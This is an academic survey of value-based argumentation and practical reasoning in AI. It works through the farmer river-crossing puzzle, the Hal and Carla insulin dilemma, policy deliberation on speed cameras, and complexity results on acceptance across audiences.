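A state records what is on each bank. There are six joint actions: everyone does nothing; the farmer rows alone, with the seeds, with the dog or with the chicken; or everyone continues home. The animals are assumed to eat whenever they can, so if the farmer leaves the dog with the chicken, the dog eats the chicken as part of the same joint action. This assumption makes the animals predictable, so question 17 does not arise.

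The farmer cares most about keeping his chicken and seeds. His second value is progress, which he promotes by taking a possession to the far bank and demotes by returning to an earlier state. His third is a weaker form of progress, here called minor progress, which he demotes by bringing a possession back. His last is friendship, which he promotes by travelling with his dog.

At the start, doing nothing repeats a state. If he rows alone or with the seeds, the dog eats the chicken. Rowing with the dog promotes both progress and friendship, but the chicken eats the seeds, which matter more to him. Rowing with the chicken promotes progress and demotes nothing, so he does that. He then chooses each later move in the same way:

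| Crossing | Near bank before | Far bank before | Move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | farmer, dog, chicken, seeds | nothing | takes the chicken over | promotes progress at no cost |
| 2 | dog, seeds | farmer, chicken | rows back alone | the other moves repeat a state |
| 3 | farmer, dog, seeds | chicken | takes the dog over | promotes progress and friendship |
| 4 | seeds | farmer, dog, chicken | brings the chicken back | demotes only minor progress |
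| 5 | farmer, chicken, seeds | dog | takes the seeds over | promotes progress at no cost |
| 6 | chicken | farmer, dog, seeds | rows back alone | demotes nothing |
| 7 | farmer, chicken | dog, seeds | takes the chicken over | promotes progress at no cost |

The farmer never looks beyond the next state. A standard search program would find two solutions, because the dog and the seeds can cross in either order. The farmer's friendship with his dog determines which order he chooses.

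Choosing two of these moves requires rules beyond the framework described so far. At crossing 3, taking the seeds and taking the dog both promote progress, so the arguments for them tie, as the arguments for cameras and for driver education did. The argument from friendship is too weak to defeat the argument for the seeds, so the farmer can choose only by adding a rule that ties go to the action with the further benefit. At crossing 4, the audience accepts an objection to every move. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call bringing the chicken back the only harmless action, but by their own definition it demotes minor progress. The farmer therefore needs another rule, to choose the move with the least serious objection.

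The solution also depends heavily on how the farmer ranks his values. Suppose he ranked friendship just above minor progress. The first five crossings would be the same, but at crossing 6 he would take the dog back with him for company. He would then take the chicken over, leaving the dog on the near bank and joining the seeds on the far one. He would be stuck there, because every move would either return to an earlier state or let the chicken eat the seeds. He cannot foresee this because he looks only one step ahead.

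Atkinson and Bench-Capon rank bringing something back above repeating a state because a return might be part of a solution. This ranking puts knowledge about how to solve the puzzle into the values, so they did some of the reasoning that a search program would otherwise do.

The value of progress is also hard to represent in the formal model. The function δ depends only on two states, but whether the farmer has been in a state before depends on his whole route. The designers therefore have to record his earlier positions as part of each state, which makes the model much larger.

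### Limits of the model

Someone has to choose the propositions, actions and values before argument can begin. In *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016) acknowledge that the diagram already fixes much of the information that could be questioned, including what actions cause and which values they promote. Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide the reasoning into three stages. Agents first agree on what is relevant and build the diagram, then establish which state they are in and what others will do, and finally choose an action. Eight of the seventeen questions (2, 3, 4 and 12 to 16) belong to the first stage.

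Their 2007 example of these eight questions needs two agents with different diagrams. One agent recognises three propositions, giving it eight states, and the other recognises only two, giving it four. The second agent can object that an action leads to a different state, or that a value the first agent cites does not exist. A program working alone from one diagram cannot successfully raise these objections, because it derives its arguments from that diagram and they always agree with it. If its designers left out the possibility that the old man will stop confiding in it, no critical question will reveal the omission.

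Atkinson and colleagues had made a similar complaint about an older design for software agents, in which designers supply a fixed library of plans and a fixed function for scoring them, so the agent considers only the options it has been given. A transition diagram still depends on the designers' choices, though it makes them easier to inspect.

*States, goals and values* adds explicit rules that define goals and determine when reaching them promotes or demotes a value. In the 2007 model, a goal is a set of propositions, and the marks showing whether an action promotes or demotes a value have no justification. Suppose Jane and Mary can each take a better job in Australia if they leave their partners behind in Britain. Under Jane's rules, success promotes happiness, so moving gets a +. Under Mary's, separation from her partner demotes happiness, so the same move gets a −. The two women may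 rank their values identically and still choose differently. Someone still has to write the rules, but because they are explicit, other people can dispute them. Mary can ask Jane, for example, whether she will really be happy so far from her partner.

The size of the diagram is another problem. Each new yes-or-no proposition can double the number of states, so twenty propositions allow more than a million. The number of joint actions is the product of each agent's number of actions, so five agents with four actions each have 1,024. A program that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to build the whole diagram, which is part of the appeal of the farmer's method, but it misses delayed effects. If the care program tells the daughter, the harm may come months later, when her father hides a more serious symptom.

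In *Taking the Long View* (2014), Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended the scheme to later states. The extended scheme classes the old man's possible silence as a risk, meaning something undesirable that cannot happen in the next state but may happen afterwards if the agent acts. Other reasons concern desirable things that an action makes possible later, or undesirable ones that it permanently rules out. To find such reasons, a program has to examine sequences of actions. With five joint actions available in each state, there are 125 sequences of three, so the program has to do much of the search that the farmer avoided.

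Finally, outcomes depend on what other agents do. Atkinson and colleagues treat chance in the same way, by adding an agent called "nature" whose choice determines the outcome. But the AATS+V definitions contain no probabilities, so unless the designers add them, an unlikely crash counts as heavily as a probable one.

Suppose both trains are waiting and both rank safety above progress. Each has an argument for moving, but it fails because the other train might move too, so both wait indefinitely. A signalling system or a convention about who goes first would solve the problem. *States, goals and values* also describes a solution in which E counts entering the tunnel as progress only when it is sure that the tunnel is safe, so E has no argument for moving while W is waiting. If W knows this, it can enter the tunnel without risking a crash.

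## The Hal and Carla insulin case worked through

Atkinson and Bench-Capon applied the whole method, from transition diagram to accepted arguments, to a dilemma from legal philosophy. Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon fall into a coma without more. Carla, also a diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, but she is out and has not given Hal permission to enter. The dilemma is whether Hal may break in and take her insulin and, if he does, whether he owes her compensation.

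Jules Coleman posed the case in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). He thought that Hal may take the insulin to save his life but should compensate Carla. George Christie disagreed in *The Notion of an Ideal Audience in Legal Argument* (2000). He argued that Hal could rightly take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. He concluded that Hal therefore has no duty to pay even if he can afford it. This inference is weak because a duty that lapses for people who can't meet it may still bind people who can, as the duty to pay income tax does.

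### Two graphs drawn by hand

Bench-Capon modelled the dispute in 2003 as a VAF with two values, life and property. Three arguments represent Coleman's position. The necessity argument, which promotes life, is that Hal may use another person's property to save himself. The property argument attacks it, because infringing Carla's rights is wrong. The payment argument attacks the property argument, because Hal does not infringe those rights if he compensates her. Both of these arguments promote property. Every audience accepts the necessity and payment arguments, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay.

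To represent Christie's view, Bench-Capon adds a poverty argument, which promotes life and attacks the payment argument. In a Dung framework, the poverty argument would defeat the payment argument, the property argument would then defeat the necessity argument, and Hal could not take the insulin at all. In the VAF, an audience that puts life first also rejects the payment argument, but it disregards the property argument's attack on the necessity argument, so Hal takes the insulin without paying. An audience that puts property first keeps the payment argument. Both audiences let Hal take the insulin but differ over compensation, as Christie and Coleman did.

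That agreement breaks down if someone objects that Hal is endangering Carla, who will need the insulin herself. The payment argument attacks this objection, since Carla can buy more insulin if Hal compensates her. But for an audience that puts life first, an argument from property can't defeat an argument from life, so the objection stands and defeats the necessity argument. Hal may then save his life only if the audience ranks life below property. Bench-Capon restores a sensible result by adding the fact that Carla has plenty of insulin, which Hal checks before taking any in Coleman's story. This fact defeats the objection under every ordering.

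Bench-Capon's 2002 paper had represented the same case differently, with six arguments. Under either ordering, Hal could take the insulin only if he replaced it before Carla needed it, and the poverty argument failed. If Carla was a pharmacist who didn't need insulin, the verdict again depended on the ordering. The two papers use much the same considerations, but Bench-Capon chose some different arguments and attacks. Deriving the arguments from a model of the situation leaves less room for such choices.

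### Four starting states and thirteen arguments

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, published the fullest version in 2008. They describe each person by three digits, for insulin, money and being alive, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Hal starts at 001 if he is penniless and at 011 if he has money. Six combinations are possible, because a person who has insulin stays alive, and two people therefore have 36 joint states. Four of these can be the starting state:

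- q₀: neither has money.
- q₁: only Carla has money.
- q₂: only Hal has money.
- q₃: both have money.

Hal has no time to buy insulin, so he must either take Carla's or die. If he takes it and has money, he can compensate her by buying her insulin. Carla can buy her own if she has money. If neither buys it, she dies. Someone therefore dies in q₀ whatever Hal does. In q₁ and q₂ both can survive, but whoever has money spends it. In q₃ both can survive and one of them keeps some money.

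The model has two values, life and freedom, and labels them separately for each person: LH and LC for Hal's and Carla's lives, and FH and FC for their freedom. Freedom means the ability to act, and a person loses it by running out of money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom, because a person must be alive to use freedom. Someone may still rank his own freedom above another person's life.

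The argument scheme and its critical questions then give thirteen arguments. Eight are about what to do:

- A1 (LH): Hal should take the insulin, or he will die.
- A2 (LC): If Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, or she will die. This attacks A1.
- A3 (LC and FC): Hal should take it and compensate her. This attacks A2 and A5.
- A5 (LC and FH): If Hal has money, he should take it and Carla should buy more. This attacks A2 and A3.
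- A7 (FC): Carla should not buy more, because she would have no money left. This attacks A5.
- A11 (FC): If only Carla has money, Hal should not take it, because replacing it would leave her with none. This attacks A1.
- A12 (FH): Hal should not compensate her, because he would have no money left. This attacks A3.
- A13 (LC): If Hal has no money, he should take it and Carla should buy more. This attacks A2.

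The other five arguments are factual and have the value truth. A4 is that Carla has money, and A6 is that she has none. A9 is that Hal has money, and A10 is that he has none. A8, that Hal cannot compensate Carla if he has no money, attacks A3.

In the printed description, A12 attacks A5, but both the results and the sense of the argument require it to attack A3. A3 and A5 also have two values each, although a VAF allows only one value per argument. Since both promote Carla's life, Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare them by their other values.

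### What Hal should do in each state

In q₀ neither Hal nor Carla has money, so A6 and A10 are true and the audience discards A4 and A9. With A9 gone, nothing attacks A8, and A8 defeats A3, since Hal cannot pay. A6 defeats A5 and A13, since Carla cannot buy. Every argument that attacked A2 has failed, so the audience accepts A2. A2's attack on A1 fails only if the audience prefers Hal's life to Carla's. A11 attacks A1 too, but an audience that ranks LH above LC also ranks LH above FC. The accepted set is {A2, A6, A7, A8, A10, A11, A12}, plus A1 if LH > LC. An audience that accepts both A1 and A2 acknowledges the danger to Carla and lets Hal take the insulin anyway.

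In q₂ only Hal has money, so A6 and A9 are true. A9 defeats A8, because Hal can pay, and A6 defeats A5, because Carla cannot buy. The only remaining attack on A3 comes from A12, and it fails if the audience ranks Carla's life above Hal's money. In that case the audience accepts A3, which defeats A2, and A11 is then the only remaining attack on A1. If the audience also ranks LH above FC, it accepts both A1 and A3, and Hal takes the insulin and compensates Carla.

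If the audience instead ranks Hal's money above Carla's life, A12 defeats A3 and A2 stands. But this audience must rank Hal's life above his money, and therefore above Carla's life, so A2 cannot defeat A1. Hal takes the insulin, keeps his money, and lets Carla die.

The same steps for q₁ and q₃ complete the table:

| Starting state | Hal's money | Carla's money | "Take" (A1) accepted if | "Compensate" (A3) accepted if |
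|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | no | no | LH > LC | never |
| q₁ | no | yes | LH > FC | never |
| q₂ | yes | no | LH > FC | LC > FH |
| q₃ | yes | yes | LH > FC | FC > FH |

In q₃, an audience that ranks FH above FC accepts A5 instead of A3, so Carla pays for the replacement. If the audience has no preference between FH and FC, there are two preferred extensions, one with A3 and one with A5.

### Five orderings

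Atkinson and Bench-Capon define five orderings, which differ in how much weight Hal gives to his own interests. Putting them into the conditions above gives a verdict for each state:

| Ordering | Hal's ranking | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | (LH = LC) > (FH = FC) | leaves it | takes it | takes it, pays | takes it, may pay |
| Self-interested | LH > LC > FH > FC | takes it | takes it | takes it, pays | takes it, doesn't pay |
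| Selfish | LH > FH > LC > FC | takes it | takes it | takes it, doesn't pay | takes it, doesn't pay |
| Noble | LC > LH > FC > FH | leaves it | takes it | takes it, pays | takes it, pays |
| Sacrificial | LC > FC > LH > FH | leaves it | leaves it | takes it only if he pays | takes it only if he pays |

Other orderings are possible. Someone might value the two lives equally but prefer one person's freedom to the other's.

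The morally correct ordering treats the two people equally. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that someone considering the problem in the abstract might turn out to be either Hal or Carla, and so has no reason to favour either. Self-interested Hal ranks both lives above anyone's money, but he ranks his own life above Carla's and his own money above hers. Selfish Hal ranks his own money above Carla's life, which makes a difference only in q₂, where he lets her die.

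Oddly, the morally correct verdict in q₀ is that Hal must leave the insulin and die, because A2's attack on A1 succeeds when the two lives are ranked equally. This depends on A1 not attacking A2 in return. If arguments for and against the same action always attacked each other, there would be two preferred extensions and Hal could choose. In its discussion of legislation, the same paper treats the two deaths in q₀ as equally bad. One might favour Carla because the insulin is hers, but the 2008 model has no value for ownership.

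### What Hal does not know

Hal knows whether he has money himself, but not whether Carla does. Without money, he cannot tell q₀ from q₁, and with money, he cannot tell q₂ from q₃. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore say that an ordering justifies an action only if the action appears in every preferred extension which that ordering produces, in every state Hal might be in. They then grade actions by the ordering that justifies them:

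- An action is obligatory if the morally correct ordering justifies it.
- If the morally correct ordering justifies no action, one that the self-interested ordering justifies is excusable, one that the noble ordering justifies is praiseworthy, and one that the sacrificial ordering justifies is supererogatory, meaning beyond what morality normally requires. All of these are permissible.
- An action that only the selfish ordering justifies is prudent but not permissible.

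Suppose Hal has money. The morally correct ordering has one extension in q₂ and two in q₃, and all three contain A1, so taking the insulin is obligatory. The noble and sacrificial orderings justify compensating Carla in both states. Under the self-interested ordering, Hal pays in q₂ but not in q₃, so that ordering doesn't determine whether he should compensate her. Only the selfish ordering justifies keeping the money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla, even though she may have had money.

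By their own definitions, however, compensating Carla is praiseworthy rather than obligatory, because one of the morally correct extensions in q₃ leaves it out, even though not compensating her is impermissible. In everyday usage and in standard logics of obligation, an action is obligatory if every alternative to it is impermissible. The grades need a further rule to that effect, since without one they classify the least Hal is allowed to do as praiseworthy.

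If Hal has no money, the morally correct and noble orderings both justify leaving the insulin in q₀ and taking it in q₁, so neither ordering justifies the same choice in both states. The self-interested ordering justifies taking the insulin in both states, which makes taking it excusable, and the sacrificial ordering justifies leaving it in both. Either choice may turn out to be wrong. If Hal takes the insulin in q₀, he puts his own life before Carla's, and if he leaves it in q₁, he dies to spare her an expense she could have met. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think requiring the sacrifice would be too demanding. Carla would have to be selfish to expect it, since selfish Carla and sacrificial Hal have the same ordering.

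They compare their grades with those of the philosopher Paul McNamara, who calls an act supererogatory if it does more than the minimum that morality demands. In their terms, a noble Hal does this. They reserve "supererogatory" for the sacrificial ordering because concern for others can go too far, as it does in q₁, and they mention "God preserve us from saints", a saying among Church of England clergy.

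The test for justification, like the transition diagrams, does not include probabilities, so Hal has the same excuse whether he is almost certain that Carla is penniless or almost certain that she is rich. Most people would judge him more harshly in the first case, and so would a court that asked what he had reason to believe.

### Four candidate laws

Atkinson and Bench-Capon next ask what law a legislature should make for people in Hal's position. They assume that a just law treats citizens equally, so the legislature has to use the morally correct ordering, and that it wants the best outcome for everyone taken together. In q₁ and q₂ it wants both people to survive. In q₃ it also wants both to survive, but it doesn't mind who ends up with the money. In q₀ it doesn't mind who dies. They consider four laws:

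- Law 1: Hal must take the insulin. In q₂ Carla may die, because nothing makes Hal compensate her, and in q₀ the law favours Hal.
- Law 2: Hal may not take the insulin unless he compensates Carla. In q₁ he dies, although she could have bought more.
- Law 3: Hal may take the insulin, but must compensate Carla if he can. This leads to a good outcome in every state, but in q₃ it favours Carla, who always keeps her money.
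- Law 4: Hal must take the insulin, and must compensate Carla if he can. This also leads to a good outcome in every state, but it favours Hal in q₀ and Carla in q₃.

None of the four is both even-handed and sure to work, so a legislature that insists on being even-handed can only permit Hal to take the insulin and permit him to pay, and trust him not to be selfish in q₂ or sacrificial in q₁. Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow that a legislature may prefer Law 3, accepting that it favours Carla in q₃ in order to protect her in q₂. Law 3 is close to Coleman's position, and permitting both is close to Christie's. The analysis is therefore closer to Coleman on what Hal morally should do and to Christie on what the law may demand of him.

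The requirement that rules out Law 3 is stricter than the argument for equality justifies. Someone who might turn out to be either Hal or Carla has no reason to fear a rule that lets the owner of the insulin keep her money in q₃. The rule favours a role, and nobody knows in advance who will have it. Many ordinary laws also favour a role, such as the law that makes debtors repay their creditors.

A fifth law would also do better in theory. It would permit Hal to take the insulin and oblige him to compensate Carla only if he can pay and she cannot. This gives the same results as Law 3 except in q₃, where it leaves the choice to Hal. But Hal doesn't know whether the duty applies to him, and Carla would have a motive to claim she is poor.

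### The program and the waiting game

In *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney turned the case into a working program. The simple model had allowed some arguments that made no sense in the story, such as Hal buying insulin instead of breaking in. They therefore recorded whether the shops are open, and divided health into good, critical and dead, and money into none, enough for insulin and more than enough. Each agent then has sixteen possible states, and the pair has 256.

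Each agent lists its arguments, from the one that promotes its favourite value down to the one that demotes it, and tries them in that order. An argument has to survive three critical questions: whether the action might lead to a state the agent wants to avoid, whether the other agent might fail to play its part, and whether everything that can happen afterwards will be worse than the present. If no argument that promotes a value survives, the agent looks for the action that does the least damage by its own ordering of values.

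In the run described in detail, both agents are selfish and have money. Hal takes the insulin. The shops open, but neither agent acts for one round, so Carla becomes critically ill. Then she buys her own insulin and recovers. Both agents had considered the danger to her health and dismissed it, because the program lets an agent discount a risk if the other agent also has reason to avoid it. This rule is reasonable for one agent, but it fails when two agents apply it to each other, because each relies on the other to act.

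The program otherwise agreed with the analysis on paper. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that when both agents had money, Hal compensated Carla only if he was noble or sacrificial, as in the last column of the table of orderings. When neither had money, one of them died.

### The State as a third agent

Chorley and Bench-Capon, in *Modelling State Intervention*, then asked whether a government could prevent such deaths. Their State is a third agent that can give insulin to a citizen who has none. It can also fine a citizen who took someone else's insulin without compensating the owner, provided the taker can pay. It values its citizens' lives (L), their money (F) and its own reserves (FS).

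A single VAF cannot handle this situation. Some arguments are about what the State should do and others about what Carla should do, and the two have different orderings, so there is no one audience to evaluate the whole graph. Chorley and Bench-Capon let each agent choose for itself and observed the result. With selfish citizens, Hal always took the insulin and never compensated Carla. The rest depended on the State's ordering:

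| State's ordering | Neither has money | Only Hal has money | Only Carla has money | Both have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L > FS > F | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin |
| L > F > FS | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin |
| FS > L > F | does nothing | fines Hal | Carla buys insulin | fines Hal, Carla buys insulin |

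If the State puts life first, nobody dies, but Carla stops buying insulin even if she can afford it. She knows the State will not let her die, so she forces it to supply her, although in the first row it would rather keep its reserves. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this to the British National Health Service, which supplied medicines free and later introduced prescription charges because people who could pay were not paying.

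The State could check whether Carla can afford insulin before giving her any, but this makes sense only if it ranks its own reserves above its citizens' money. Carla also has to know the State's ordering, because she will die if she wrongly expects help from a State with the third ordering. If officials had discretion over whom to help, she would be rash not to buy insulin when she could.

Once Carla's life is no longer in danger, Hal has no reason to compensate her. A fine takes as much from him as compensation would, so he may as well wait for it. Chorley and Bench-Capon suggest a larger fine or a new value, respect for law, which Hal demotes for as long as he owes Carla. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the larger fine works only if Hal has more than enough money. They also report that even a selfish Hal will compensate Carla if he gives enough weight to the new value, but this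 follows from giving him a motive stronger than his love of money.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon take this as a warning that a well-intentioned State works against the development of a moral sense. The simulation can't support that claim, because the agents' value orderings never change. A selfish Hal would not have compensated Carla even without the State. The State's help does change what a self-interested Hal does, since he would pay to save Carla's life but not to save her money. He still values her life as much as before, but no longer has occasion to act on it. Whether real people become less considerate under such a State depends on how values change over time, which the model does not represent.

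### Hare on where principles come from

Atkinson and Bench-Capon took the idea behind this work from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare describes people at one extreme who know what to do as soon as they see the general features of a situation, and people at the other who won't decide even a familiar case until they have examined every detail. Wiser people, in Hare's view, think hard about a serious problem and then crystallize their answer "into a not too specific or detailed form" that they can reuse. Atkinson and Bench-Capon infer that moral norms result from serious moral reasoning rather than being an input to it.

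The insulin case does yield principles of this kind. A separate rule for each of the four states would be too specific, since Hal never knows exactly which state he is in. One rule for all four would ignore whether he has money, which he does know. Two rules are more useful. If Hal has money, he should take the insulin and compensate Carla, and if he has none, he may take the insulin but need not. An agent could store these rules and reuse them without repeating the calculation. Nobody had to program them in, and they come with a record of the arguments behind them.

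However, Atkinson and Bench-Capon also built other principles into the calculation: life ranks above freedom, a moral ordering treats people equally, and an action that only the selfish ordering justifies is impermissible. If they had left out the last principle, Hal could have let Carla die in q₂ without blame. They also chose which values to include. In 2008 they replaced property with freedom, so the breach of Carla's rights, the main objection to Hal in 2003, no longer counted against him.

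Hare could accept some of this. He held that anyone who makes a moral judgement is committed to the same judgement about every relevantly similar case, regardless of who is in which position, so he would have seen equal treatment as part of moral reasoning itself. The ranking of life above freedom is harder to explain this way. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that life ranks higher because it is a precondition for freedom, but this doesn't settle how one person's life compares with another's freedom, and that comparison decides whether Hal takes the insulin in q₁ and whether he pays in q₂. So in this example, Hare's idea holds for rules about what to do, such as "take it and compensate", but the reasoning did not produce the ranking of values that those rules depend on.

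## What different audiences accept, and how they can still argue

Since the ranking of values has to come from somewhere else, it helps to know which conclusions depend on it. An argument in a VAF can have one of three statuses:

- It is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it.
- It is subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it.
- It is indefensible if no audience accepts it.

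By these definitions, an objectively acceptable argument is also subjectively acceptable. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne avoid this overlap in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (2005) by using "subjectively acceptable" only for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject.

People have a reason to argue about values only when an argument is acceptable under some rankings of those values but not others. If an argument is objectively acceptable, two people who rank their values differently should both accept it, and if one doesn't, their disagreement has a cause other than how they rank values. An indefensible argument fails under every ranking, so its supporter needs a new argument or a new fact.

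### Cameras, education or neither

The debate about road deaths contains examples of all three. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, in *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*, built their model of it in stages, as if from replies to a Green Paper, the document with which a British government invites comments before it settles on a policy. Sceptics doubt that slower traffic means fewer deaths, so the model includes nature as an agent. It counts the intrusion on privacy as a loss of freedom. Apart from doing nothing, the government then faces five possible outcomes:

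| Government | Motorists | Deaths | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| installs cameras | slow down | fall | life, compliance | freedom |
| installs cameras | slow down | do not fall | compliance | freedom |
| installs cameras | keep speeding | do not fall | budget, through fines | freedom |
| educates drivers | slow down | fall | life, compliance | budget |
| educates drivers | keep speeding, but drive better | fall | life | budget |

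Of the five arguments for acting, three are for cameras, based on life, compliance and budget, and two are for education, based on life and compliance. The two arguments against are the objections about freedom and cost.

The government first has to decide what it believes about the facts. Suppose it concludes that cameras will slow motorists down and that slower traffic will save lives. The argument for cameras as a source of fines is then indefensible, because a factual argument defeats it and every audience ranks truth first. The two arguments against acting are objectively acceptable because nothing attacks them, so the government accepts both even if it overrides one.

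The other four arguments depend on the ranking. Cameras remain an option if life or compliance ranks above freedom, and education does if life or compliance ranks above budget. The four values have twenty-four possible orderings, which give these results:

| Ranking | Number of orderings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget first, freedom third or fourth | 4 | cameras |
| Freedom first, budget third or fourth | 4 | education |
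| Budget and freedom in the first two places | 4 | neither |
| Life or compliance first | 12 | cameras and education tie |

Atkinson and colleagues say that a government would choose education if it ranked freedom first, then budget, life and compliance, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon repeat this in their later overview. But by their own definition of defeat, the cost objection defeats both arguments for education under that ranking, so the government would do nothing. To choose education, it would have to rank life or compliance above budget.

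A different view of the facts can change the reason for a policy without changing the policy. A government that ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, would still install speed cameras if it believed motorists would keep speeding, but its reason would now be the revenue from fines.

People can also agree on a policy for different reasons, which the three statuses don't capture. Suppose one minister ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, and another ranks budget first, then compliance, freedom and life. Both want cameras, one to save lives and the other to enforce the law. If they are the only audiences, the choice is unanimous, but neither argument for cameras is objectively acceptable. To find common ground, a program therefore has to compare the actions audiences choose as well as the arguments they accept.

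### Which arguments can survive every ranking

Audiences with opposite rankings can agree even about an argument that another one attacks, as in the ring of three arguments. In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon compares two rings of four arguments, in which a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d, and d attacks a. If a and b share one value and c and d share another, both audiences accept a and c, and b and d are indefensible. If the values alternate around the ring, one audience accepts a and c and the other accepts b and d, so they agree on none of the four arguments.

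The difference is that only the first ring has attacks between arguments with the same value. Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson prove in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* that if no argument attacks another with the same value, the only objectively acceptable arguments are those that nothing attacks. An audience that ranks an attacked argument's value first accepts the argument, because every attack on it fails. An audience that ranks an attacker's value first accepts the attacker and so rejects its target. Apart from disputes of fact, people who might rank their values in any order can therefore be sure of agreeing on an attacked argument only if some attacks are between arguments with the same value. The care program's two health arguments, one for telling the daughter and one for keeping quiet, conflict in this way.

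### The cost of checking every ranking

Bench-Capon's procedure is fast for one audience. The obvious way to find out whether any audience accepts an argument is to run the procedure for every ordering of the values, but nine values have 362,880 orderings. Deciding whether at least one audience accepts an argument (subjective acceptance) is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed ordering, but no known method always finds a suitable one quickly. Deciding whether every audience accepts the argument (objective acceptance) is coNP-complete. A program can quickly check an ordering under which the argument is rejected, and one such ordering disproves objective acceptance, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists.

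The proof by Bench-Capon and colleagues translates a standard logic puzzle into a VAF. The puzzle lists conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the solver must choose true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. Each letter becomes a ring of four arguments with two alternating values, one for "true" and one for "false", and whichever value ranks higher is the choice for that letter. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks a target argument. If the ranking makes the condition hold, an argument in one of the rings defeats the condition's argument. The target is subjectively acceptable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for subjective acceptance would also solve the puzzle, which is NP-complete.

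A pair of values is critical for an argument if some audience that ranks the pair one way accepts the argument and no audience that ranks it the other way does. Life and freedom are critical for the argument that cameras save lives, because the freedom objection always defeats it if freedom ranks higher. Budget and life are not critical for it. Identifying a critical pair combines both hard problems, since it requires finding an audience that accepts the argument and showing that no audience that ranks the pair the other way does.

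Starting from a complete position is easier. If someone lists all the arguments she accepts, Bench-Capon and colleagues' method can quickly find a ranking of values that yields exactly that list, or show that none does. Whenever one argument on her list attacks another, she must prefer the value of the one under attack. Every argument she leaves out must be defeated by an argument on the list. A minister who accepts both the freedom objection and the argument that cameras save lives implicitly ranks life above freedom.

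Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) call the intractability of the two acceptance problems an important limitation on real-world use. Subjective acceptance is NP-complete even when the graph of arguments is a binary tree, which has no cycles. Dunne's *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* uses a second graph, whose nodes are the values, with an arrow from one value to another when an argument with the first attacks an argument with the second. It identifies a large class of frameworks, defined by the shape of this graph, for which a program can decide both problems in polynomial time. If no argument attacks another with the same value, the problems are easier still, since a program only has to check whether anything attacks the argument being tested.

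In practice, most disputes may involve too few values for this to matter. The speed-camera debate has only twenty-four orderings. Nofal and colleagues also found a method that usually avoids trying every ordering. It starts from the argument in question, follows the attacks backwards, and stops when it returns to an earlier value after passing through a different one. Suppose A and C are arguments from life, B is an argument from freedom, and A attacks B, which attacks C. The method can ignore A when assessing C. If life ranks higher, B's attack on C fails, so C needs no defence. If freedom ranks higher, A's attack on B fails, so A cannot defend C.

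On 428 random frameworks with nine values, this method examined about six orderings on average. Where it was enough to know that one value comes first, that counted as one ordering. The method took about a tenth of a second, while trying every ordering took about 46 seconds. With fifteen values the average rose to 83 orderings, and the growth may be exponential. Real disputes may be harder or easier than these random frameworks.

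### Whose ranking governs a debate

Listeners accept a claim only if it is acceptable on their own ranking of values, whatever the speaker's ranking. Bench-Capon models persuasion as a game in which a defender states a claim and a challenger attacks it. Each reply must attack the previous argument, but the challenger may also go back and try a different attack. Only the challenger may declare a preference between values, and that preference cancels any attack that fails under it.

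In a Dung framework, a challenger who runs out of replies could point to another preferred extension that leaves out the claim. A full ranking of values leaves only one preferred extension, so the challenger has to accept the claim. But if the claim is not objectively acceptable, the challenger can choose a different ranking that defeats it.

He has less freedom if he also has something to defend. Bench-Capon illustrates this with Hal and Carla, using the necessity, property, payment and poverty arguments and the objection that Hal is endangering Carla. He adds a sixth argument, that poverty is no defence for theft, here called the theft argument. It promotes property and attacks the poverty argument. The necessity argument attacks it. An audience that puts life first accepts the property, poverty and theft arguments and the danger objection. An audience that puts property first accepts the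 necessity, payment and theft arguments.

Suppose the defender claims that Hal may take the insulin, and the challenger claims that Hal must pay for it. To protect the payment argument from the poverty argument, the challenger has to rank property above life. The payment argument then defeats the danger objection, which was the challenger's only effective reply to the necessity argument. The defender can't reject payment, because the only ranking that supports the necessity argument also supports the payment argument. Each has to accept the other's claim, which Bench-Capon calls mutual persuasion. Christie's view that Hal may take the insulin without paying combines the necessity and poverty arguments. Each is subjectively acceptable, but no ranking in this framework supports both.

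A speaker may have to use reasons that don't convince him. Bench-Capon argues that this need not be insincere, because the speaker believes the claim on other grounds. But this doesn't show that he is sincere about his reasons. Suppose the care program recommends that the old man talk to his daughter for the sake of his health. If it tells him that doing so will protect his independence, he may reasonably assume that this is the purpose of the recommendation.

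In deliberation, a group has to decide together and nobody's ranking of values takes precedence, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat finding a ranking that everyone can accept as one purpose of the discussion. The group need not settle every difference. For example, ministers who all rank budget first and life second can accept cameras as a way to save lives, even if they disagree about whether freedom outranks compliance.

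### A ranking that emerges from the debate

So far, each person has had a ranking or been free to declare one. Bench-Capon and colleagues base a dialogue on Searle's point that people often form their preferences while deciding. A person starts with arguments she wants to keep, arguments she refuses to use, and optional ones she will use if they help. An opponent looks for weaknesses, and she tries to repair them.

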